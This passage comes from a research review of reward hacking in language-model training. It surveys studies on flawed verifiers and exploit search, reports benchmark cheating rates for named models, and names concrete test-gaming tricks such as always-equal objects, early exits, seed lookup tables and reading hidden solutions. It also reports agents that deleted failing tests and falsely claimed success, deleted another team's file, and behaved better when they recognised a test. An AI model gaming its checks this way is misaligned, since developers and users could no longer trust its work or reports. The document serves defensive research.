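The slope is 1.81 for verifiers that overrate on average and 0.77 for those that underrate. The selection errors come from a second audit, on the same sets of rules as the training. In the first sufficiency run, the equation gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. The last factor is included because a verifier that gives every answer the same score can have little effect on training, even if its rankings are terrible. For the outcome-only verifier, the equation gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

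The evidence against gap size is weaker than this fit suggests. In the first audit, mean absolute gap ranks the eight verifiers in almost the same order as selection error. Only the outdated-rules and 5% noise verifiers swap places, and their selection errors differ by 0.001. Other comparisons distinguish the two measures more clearly. Late in training, the outdated-rules verifier had a larger gap than the outcome-only verifier or any noisy one, but did less harm. In the second audit, its mean signed gap was −0.083 and it did at most 0.031 of damage. The recall-only verifier's mean signed gap was smaller in magnitude, at +0.052, but it did 0.179 of damage.

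The effect of whether a verifier scores too high or too low is also hard to separate from the effect of randomness. All the verifiers that underrated explanations and did damage were noisy, while those that overrated explanations had systematic flaws. The direction of the error can also depend on which outputs the audit includes. On the test explanations, the model judge's scores were 0.067 too low on average. On explanations from the model being trained, at the start of training, the judge's score was 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. The researchers informally expected hacking based on the second result, but the judge ranked explanations well and training went about as well as with the exact reward.

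### What did not replicate

The researchers ran the experiment again with different software, two base models and several training set-ups. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. The size was very different, though. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The equation, fitted to the original runs, overestimated the damage in the first of these repeats:

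| Verifier | Predicted damage | Observed damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Coarse features | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Outdated rules | 0.051 | −0.004 |

The verifiers that had caused padding caused it again, and those that had been harmless stayed close to harmless. Verifiers that overrate still had the steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval is 1.0 to 10.5. A developer can therefore use this kind of audit to help choose between verifiers, but not to predict how much a flawed one will reduce the true reward.

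Arunkumar and colleagues found that the difference in size was not explained by the number of trainable parameters, the precision of the base model's weights or the precision of the trained weights. They conclude that a model must reach a certain level of competence before it learns to hack, because giving one small model a better start raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. That increase of 0.070 has a combined standard error of about 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance.

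The researchers also tested the models on real access rules from 14 public sources, five of which were held out. The model trained to pad kept padding on these rules, and had the highest average score of the six models tested, at 0.779. The score combines precision and recall, and its penalty for citing extra features was too small to offset the gain from citing nearly every relevant one. The six scores are too close to rank reliably, but a developer who looked only at the combined score would not have detected the padding.

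### Random and systematic errors

Some studies find that models tolerate a fairly unreliable verifier, while others find that small flaws ruin training. Much of this disagreement disappears once random errors are separated from systematic ones. Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability a and rejects any correct one with probability b, drawing each error afresh. For a model that is right with probability p,

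expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

As long as the error rates a and b add up to less than 1, the model can raise its expected reward only by being right more often. With both rates at 15%, the expected reward is 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. It still rises with accuracy, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. No type of wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any other, so the model has nothing to exploit.

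Now suppose the verifier's only mistake is that it always accepts the lookup program from the sorting example. Its overall error rate may be 1 in 10,000, far below 15%, but the lookup program earns full reward every time. A test suite gives a program the same result on every run, so its mistakes are usually consistent like this one.

*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) covers random errors and, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, finds error rates of up to 15% tolerable when the reward depends on the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues' own 15% verifier did harm, but the two figures are not comparable because misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts 1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80% of explanations. The training method also matters. In an early version without a limit on the size of updates, a model trained with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward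 of 0.083. One of the models trained on the exact reward also fell, to 0.401, so the noise was not the only cause.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) adds systematic errors to arithmetic checks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) is a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges and generalises when models train on outcome checks. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors in the two directions on school mathematics. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the results.

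| Study | Errors covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random | Little harm at rates up to about 15% |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Random, in each direction | Rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones |
| Egashira and colleagues | Systematic, added deliberately | Anything from slower learning to collapse, which the overall error rate does not predict |
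| Khalifa and colleagues | Flaws in an outcome check that a model can exploit | Models hack the reward |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Random and systematic | Noise weakens learning, and some systematic errors lead to padding |

Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that when errors were random, wrongful rejection was worse than wrongful acceptance, which limits the advice to prefer a verifier that underrates. Overrating is especially dangerous when it is systematic and the model can produce the overrated outputs.

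### What a model learns about its reward

A model trained on an exploitable reward may learn more than a single exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tests whether the model also gets better at judging when a wrong solution will be accepted and why, an ability the paper calls PRIME. Its main experiments train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming-contest problems. The proxy tests have three known weaknesses: a program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. A complete test harness serves as the oracle.

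During training, the pass rate on the proxy tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the oracle's tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By step 164, at least a quarter of solutions were hacks, the paper's threshold for sustained hacking.

Throughout training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions that pass the proxy tests and fail the oracle's. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what made the exploit work. Two judge models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three replies got at least 4. The score rose above 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

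The score also provided information beyond the current hacking rate. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later for checkpoints that had not yet reached sustained hacking.

| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Middle PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than a model with a low score that was already hacking 15–30% of the time. The score predicts how common hacking will become, not whether it will start. In one example from the paper, the model was already using the always-equal object at step 40. The questions also require solutions that fool the proxy, so they can be used to predict that a model is about to exploit a known blind spot, but not to find an unknown one.

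The most important result for developers comes from changing the reward partway through training. At about step 180, when 40% of solutions were hacks, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the oracle's reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and hacking rose back above the 25% threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. For other copies, they fixed two of the reward's three weaknesses, and the copies switched to exploiting the third.

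The model may have retained the exploits it had practised, which would explain the quick return without a general understanding of rewards. The paper's evidence for something broader comes from the model's internal activations. Removing the patterns associated with PRIME cut hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. It also made ordinary failures more common, so the patterns may be involved in passing tests honestly too.

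An experiment at Anthropic gives more direct evidence that a model trained to exploit some flaws can come to exploit others. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it does not belong. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing all 52 as real, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other five, and the researchers removed fine-tuning examples where any of those five could have applied.

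The model exploited the five held-out flaws much more often after training that rewarded exploitation. Reading about the flaws beforehand had hardly changed the rate. The trained model also exploited new flaws described only in its prompt. For example, after seeing a news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about solar panels.

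This makes it less reassuring that a short run may never produce a very rare exploit. If training on common exploits makes a model more likely to try others it has information about, how often it tries an exploit at the start is a poor guide to how often it will later. The experiment made this unusually easy, because the documents stated each flaw outright and the training rewarded dozens of them. Marks and colleagues deliberately built the model to test auditing methods, so it does not show how often such behaviour arises in ordinary training.

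### How often do current models cheat?

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less than most of their competitors in a public comparison released in early December 2026. The comparison, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, is run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security. It averages how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

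| Model | Developer | Average rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates, out of 20, are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of only 4%. The definition of cheating also covers more than exploiting a score. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

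These rates measure how inclined a model is to exploit a flaw when it meets one. How often a model cheats also depends on how exploitable the reward is, meaning which outputs it overrates and by how much. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on the same tasks and measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. The differences between those rates reflect the models, but the average also reflects how many shortcuts the designers left open and how tempting those shortcuts were. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants exploits in coding tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses them. This makes the measurement more reliable, but a low rate would still not show that the original tasks had no other exploits.

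Measured cheating rates can vary considerably with the choice of test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered it only from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's good results may therefore depend on it recognising a test. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted in the grading of a real coding task. peralice describes these results as tentative, after only a couple of days' work.

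Other evidence suggests that cheating has not disappeared. In July 2026, all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents in ordinary use seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set.

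For someone using a finished model, its inclination to hack matters most, and a fall from 63% to 1% is a large improvement. That fall is much weaker evidence about whether a developer can safely train the next model on a given reward. In the PRIME experiment, the model hacked 3% of the time after training on the oracle's reward, but training on the flawed reward raised the rate back to 25% in 22 steps. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.8% and earns one unit more reward than the alternatives reaches 99.4% at the optimum.

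## How can exploits be searched for before training?

An audit of 1,000 ordinary answers will usually miss an exploit that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts. A deliberate search is more likely to find it, because it concentrates on outputs that are likely to receive undeservedly high rewards. The table describes five approaches.

| Approach | What goes in | What it searches | What counts as a hit | What a clean result means |
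|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier fuzzing | Tasks with known answers, and rules for spoiling the answers | The spoiled answers | The verifier accepts a wrong answer | The verifier rejects these kinds of wrong answer |
| Exploit generation | A task, its tests and an attacking model | Solutions the attacker writes | A wrong solution passes the tests | This attacker found nothing in this many attempts |
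| Adversarial training | A reward model, and a second model trained to exploit it | Answers the second model learns to give | A bad answer gets a high reward | This training did not lead to an exploit |
| Importance sampling | A known exploit, and a copy of the model altered to use it more | The copy's outputs | The output uses the exploit | The exploit is rare, unless the copy misses the usual way of reaching it |
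| Planted exploits | A flaw that the auditor adds | Attempts by an agent | The agent uses the flaw | The agent did not use this flaw |

A hit is good evidence of a flaw if the auditor can confirm that the output is wrong. Finding no hits is weaker evidence that the reward has no flaw, because the result depends on which outputs the search could reach.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing is an old way to test software by automatically feeding it many strange inputs and watching for failures. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to verifiers. The fuzzer takes a task with a known answer and uses rules to generate wrong answers. If the correct sum is 12, for instance, one rule produces a text that mentions 12 but ends with a different answer. For coding tasks, one rule produces a program that prints the expected output without returning it. Arunkumar and colleagues' padded test explanations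 are a small, hand-written version of the same idea.

Two verifiers then score every answer. The loose one contains deliberate bugs, and the strict one has them fixed. An answer that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the loose verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
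|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools, written in the JSON data format | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

The middle figures are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they don't measure how often real verifiers fail, because the author chose both the bugs and the answers that trigger them. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most, cutting the number from 374 to 187, and three further checks brought it to zero.

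A search that saw only the reward and chose from a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. If each query were an independent random draw, about 76% of the templates would have to be exploits to give a 94% success rate in two tries, because 1 − 0.24² ≈ 0.94. The result is therefore better evidence about the pool than about how quickly a language model would find the bug.

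The strict verifier's score of zero applies only to the generated cases. Its checks and the fuzzer's rules come from the same list of bugs, so the score shows that the fixes work on faults the author had thought of. Both would omit any fault missing from that list. The tool-call and code cases also included no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero on them.

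In the paper's tests, the open-source jsonschema library accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it also could not parse any of them, so the test did not show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong content. Another open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number without marking it as final. Whether that is a bug depends on how strictly the developer wants answers marked. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify.

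### Writing wrong solutions that pass

A language model can invent mistakes that a fuzzer can't make because they aren't in its rules. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses Claude models to attack SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the model sees the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, then writes up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

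A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compares it with the official fix, first checking whether the code is identical and then running both versions on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. A task is hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the official fix.

This comparison lowered the paper's main result from 14 hackable tasks out of 49 in the first version (June 2026) to 11 (22.4%) in the November version. On the other three tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the official fix. One of the remaining exploits checks whether either of two specific test functions is running and behaves correctly only then. Another returns the text "memoryview" whatever data it receives.

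The number of hackable tasks depends heavily on the attacker. The table shows this number out of 49, first by Rajan's definition and then counting only differences on an input that the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Any difference | Difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29, 28 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the official fix, three runs | 14, 18, 15 | 5, 7, 3 |

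Together, the three runs in the second row found 35 different hackable tasks, but no single run found more than 29. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a task is safe, even against the same attacker. The first column can also overcount, because a patch may differ from the official fix and still be a valid solution, though the second column is stricter about this.

The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, where the model does not normally see the official fix. Without seeing the fix, the attacker often solved the task by accident, and 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the official fix. This may be because the shortest patch that passes is often the right one, or because the model remembers the benchmark from its training data.

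Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training. Of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result, four accepted an attacker's patch. On two of those four, the description of every accepted patch gave the same approach as the official fix, and Rajan had not kept the full code needed to check whether the patches matched it. The number of hackable tasks is therefore between two and four.

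### Do models pass hackable tasks more often?

If models exploit weak tests, they should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The June version of Rajan's paper reported that, across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the average pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult.

The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, but these results aren't independent, because every submission attempted the same 49 tasks. A few unusually easy tasks among the 14 would produce a gap for nearly every submission. To test this, Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings. About 8% had a gap at least as large, so chance could explain the original result.

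Because difficulty ratings are also coarse, a second comparison matches the random sets on whether Sonnet 5.5 could write any passing patch for the task, correct or not.

| Flagged tasks | Gap in pass rate (percentage points) | Random sets with as large a gap, matched on difficulty | The same, also matched on whether the attacker could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from the June version | 14.1 | 8% | – |
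| 11 that remain after checking | 7.6 | 25% | 50% |
| 28 from one Sonnet 5.5 run | 28.6 | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 29 found in at least two of three runs | 30.9 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The stronger attacker's flags predict higher pass rates, but mostly because an attacker can only hack tasks that it can pass in some way. The last row shows a modest effect that this does not explain, but the effect is a correlation and does not show that any submission passed by exploiting a test.

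### Repairing the tests

A developer who finds an exploit can add a test that rejects it. Rajan has a model write tests aimed at particular exploits and runs each one on the official fix. If the fix fails a test, Rajan discards the test and has the model try again. A judge model then assesses whether each remaining test would block the exploit it targets.

Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix. The model had written down what it expected the code to do without running it, and was often wrong. Rajan examined six of the faulty tests from an earlier run and found an ordinary mistake in each. One required `escape()` to decode HTML, but the function encodes it. Another supplied the same argument twice, which raises an error whatever the patch does. Adding such a test to the reward would penalise correct solutions.

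The judge was unreliable too. Rajan ran the tests on the exploits and found that 30 of the 61 "blocks" verdicts that could be checked were wrong. Only one of the seven hackable tasks that the judge reported as repaired had actually been repaired. The June version had claimed nine successful repairs out of 11 tasks. A new test repairs a task only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it, and both must be confirmed by running the test. Using this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in a public set of training data.

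In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) alternate between attack and repair, because fixing one exploit may leave others in place. They work mainly on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They move the verifier to a separate sandbox and copy across only the files it needs to score, so the agent cannot edit the tests directly. A "hacker" model then attacks the verifier with access to its code, and a "fixer" patches whatever the hacker exploits. They keep a patch only if a review finds no weakened checks, earlier honest solutions still pass, and a new solver can complete the task. The hacker then attacks the repaired version.

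GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, did this work. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded on 102 tasks at each stage. A judge model confirmed which attacks were exploits.

| Type of attempt | Original | Separate sandbox only | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
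| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The loop stops when the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. Opus 5 still exploited the final verifiers in 63.1% of attempts when it could read their code, so a verifier that Luna fails to exploit has limited protection against a better attacker. The 12.1% figure is more relevant to a policy that cannot see the code, but such a policy may still learn about the verifier from thousands of rewards.

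Repeated search did better than one large repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks per task and repaired all the flaws at once, attacks by Opus 5, which had the verifier's code, succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. Dropping the checks on the patches lowered this to 72.5%, but also lowered the success rate of honest attempts from 93.8% to 83.0%.

### How many tasks are exploitable?

The largest searches cover command-line tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) attacked 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks more than 40,000 times. This produced 395 candidates, and a more thorough search confirmed 331 of them (18% of all the tasks). Zeng and colleagues report 409 exploitable tasks (22%) in an audit of the same size, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. Neither search shows that the remaining tasks are safe.

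Newer benchmarks vary widely. Rajan attacked four released in 2026, usually once giving the attacker only what an agent would see and once adding the tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1 of 67 |

The first of these had already gone through 404 engineer-hours of repairs. Another 35 of its 100 sampled tasks accepted a patch that Rajan's checks could not classify as right or wrong.

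The low figure for the science benchmark partly reflects the method. Rajan also took correct scientific results, spoiled them by rescaling numbers or deleting values, and ran them through 40 of the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and the attacking model had found none of these flaws. One of the five checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it gave full reward when every location was missing. An attacker looks for ways to avoid the work, so it can miss the overly wide tolerances and unchecked fields that spoiling correct results reveals.

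A hackable task does not always lead a model to a wrong solution. To see what models do when nobody asks them to cheat, Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and been used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 (6.9% of all attempts) to be wrong and most of the rest harmless. With a second reviewer, the estimate is 6.4% if both must call an attempt wrong and 10.5% if either one is enough. No person checked the labels.

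One of the wrong solutions recognised the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. It is an instance, from real training data, of the lookup program in the sorting example. The share of wrong solutions was 5.4% in a second public dataset and 2.3% in a third.

### Training a model to find exploits

A reward model has no readable rules to inspect, so Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one language model to exploit it and a second, smaller network to recognise the exploits. They call the first the Hacker and the second the Auditor. The Hacker maximises the average of

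R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)

minus a KL penalty. R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. With λ at 0.5, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, while one it considers 1% likely loses 2.3. The Hacker therefore does best with answers that fool both the reward model and the Auditor.

The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred, and its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the researchers select those that score higher than the human-preferred answer and whose activations differ from a rejected answer's in an unusual direction, meaning one unlike the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The Hacker and Auditor train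 against each other, so each adapts to the other's improvements.

After this search, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it in ordinary training, where they multiply each reward by A^γ. In a test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, while the reward model scored the two groups almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The activations therefore contain information about exploits that the reward does not. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

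The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the third column, the researchers retrained the reward model using the Hacker's answers, without the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
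| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Hacker's exploits helped even without the Auditor, and adding the Auditor helped further. Gaming of coding tests was still almost five times as common as before training.

The researchers knew all three exploits in advance and had a separate measure for each. An Auditor trained on one type of exploit did not always recognise another. Detection carried over well between flattery and excessive length, but less well between either of these and coding exploits. In those cases, the Auditor rated a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer only 55–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also relies on human preferences to define a genuine answer, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other methods.

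A search may fail because the Hacker was badly trained. When the researchers rewarded the Hacker with R multiplied by A^γ, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 with the same reward model. Good answers also do well under that objective because they score highly on both R and A, so it put less pressure on the Hacker to find exploits.

### Estimating the probability of an exploit

Once a developer knows about an exploit, the next step is to find out how often the starting model would use it. Importance sampling can estimate this without waiting for the exploit to appear. The developer alters a copy of the model so that it uses the exploit often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the difference:

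estimated probability = (1/n) Σ E(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

E(yᵢ) is 1 if output yᵢ uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. The original model writes yᵢ with probability p(yᵢ), and the copy writes it with probability q(yᵢ). Both can be computed exactly by multiplying the probabilities that the respective model gives to each successive token in yᵢ.

Suppose the lookup program from the sorting example has two versions, one with a stored table and one with a chain of if-statements.

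| Version | Original model | Altered copy | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| If-statements | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

In 1,000 samples, the copy writes about 100 programs of the first version and 200 of the second. The estimate is (100 × 0.0008 + 200 × 0.0001) / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct total. If we instead drew 1,000 samples from the original model, we would find no exploit about 90% of the time.

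If the copy favours the wrong version, nearly every audit can underestimate the risk, even though the average over many audits is correct. Suppose the copy writes the stored table only once in 100,000 attempts, so its weight is 8. In 99% of audits, 1,000 samples contain no stored tables, and the estimate is 0.00002, five times too low. In almost all the others, one appears and the estimate is about 0.008, eighty times too high.

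The method works well in some settings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the copy by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. Such estimates matter because a model that rarely gives harmful answers can still give them over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely response, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

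In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the copy's weights and study events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value in 95% of repeated trials, on average. But these tests used small models and events chosen so that the researchers could work out the true probability. The method is harder to apply to exploits that depend on a long chain of reasoning.

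The research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on such exploits. It built coding problems with planted flaws, each with an insecure verifier and a secure one. It then fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on solutions that exploited some of the flaws, and estimated how often the model would exploit others. It made the copy by training the same model on exploits without any reasoning. It then had the original model continue from the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and weighted the results to correct for how likely the original was to begin that way.

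| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. It implies 0.0003 exploits in a training run of 100,000 attempts, while the measured rate implies 29. The measured rate is rough, since it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. At checkpoint 76, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is possible because the weights can be larger than 1.

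The early estimates were low because the copy reasoned openly about cheating and the original model usually did not. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the real exploits came after reasoning that contained no words like "cheat" or "bypass". The original model seemed to be writing bad code that happened to pass. The copy rarely produced this kind of reasoning, so the samples missed the most common route to an exploit.

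The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which exploitation later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because most of the ten came from models trained on unrelated data. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning on a flawed reward.

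### Planting exploits to measure what a search misses

An auditor normally doesn't know how many exploits a task contains, so they cannot say what share a search has found. If the auditor plants some exploits, they can measure the share of those that the search finds. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni copy the official solution and hidden tests of 89 Terminal Bench tasks into a folder called `admin`, which the agent can open. A program records every access to these files. Agents opened them in 359 of 2,183 completed runs.

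Researchers can use these records to test a detector. If a model that reads transcripts flagged 287 of the 359 runs, for example, it would have missed 20% of them. Its false alarms are harder to count, because an agent that never opens the folder may still exploit some other flaw.

An agent that accesses the folder is not always trying to cheat. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. In one run without further instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Access rates are easier to interpret when the prompt includes a warning.

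| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a developer can warn against exploits in general without knowing the specific flaw. Explicit instructions worked much better, but they only cover flaws the developer already knows about.

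Results for one planted flaw may not carry over to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of flaw in text-based games. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56.3% of trials but never tampered with its opponent's instructions. Similarly, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found that, of four models, GLM-5.2 opened planted files most often in one benchmark but cheated least on another, ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and can only be passed by cheating.

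The same problem affects estimates of how many unknown flaws remain. Suppose an auditor plants 20 flaws in a set of verifiers, and a search finds 18 of them along with nine that nobody planted. If the unplanted flaws are equally easy to find, the search has found 90% of them too, so there are about ten in total and one is left. But people plant flaws they can think of, and a search built by similar people may find those more easily. If the search finds only 30% of the unplanted flaws, the same results mean that there are about 30 in total and 21 are left.

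## How can a reward be checked on what the trained policy produces?

A developer can train a policy on the proxy as a trial, sample its outputs and score them with the oracle. When searching before training, the developer has to guess which outputs the proxy will overrate. Training on the proxy makes the policy produce such outputs more often without anyone having to guess, so exploits that were rare before training may be common in the trained policy's outputs. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, training raised an exploit's frequency from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 69%. At that rate, the chance that ten outputs contain no exploit is 0.31^10, or about 1 in 120,000.

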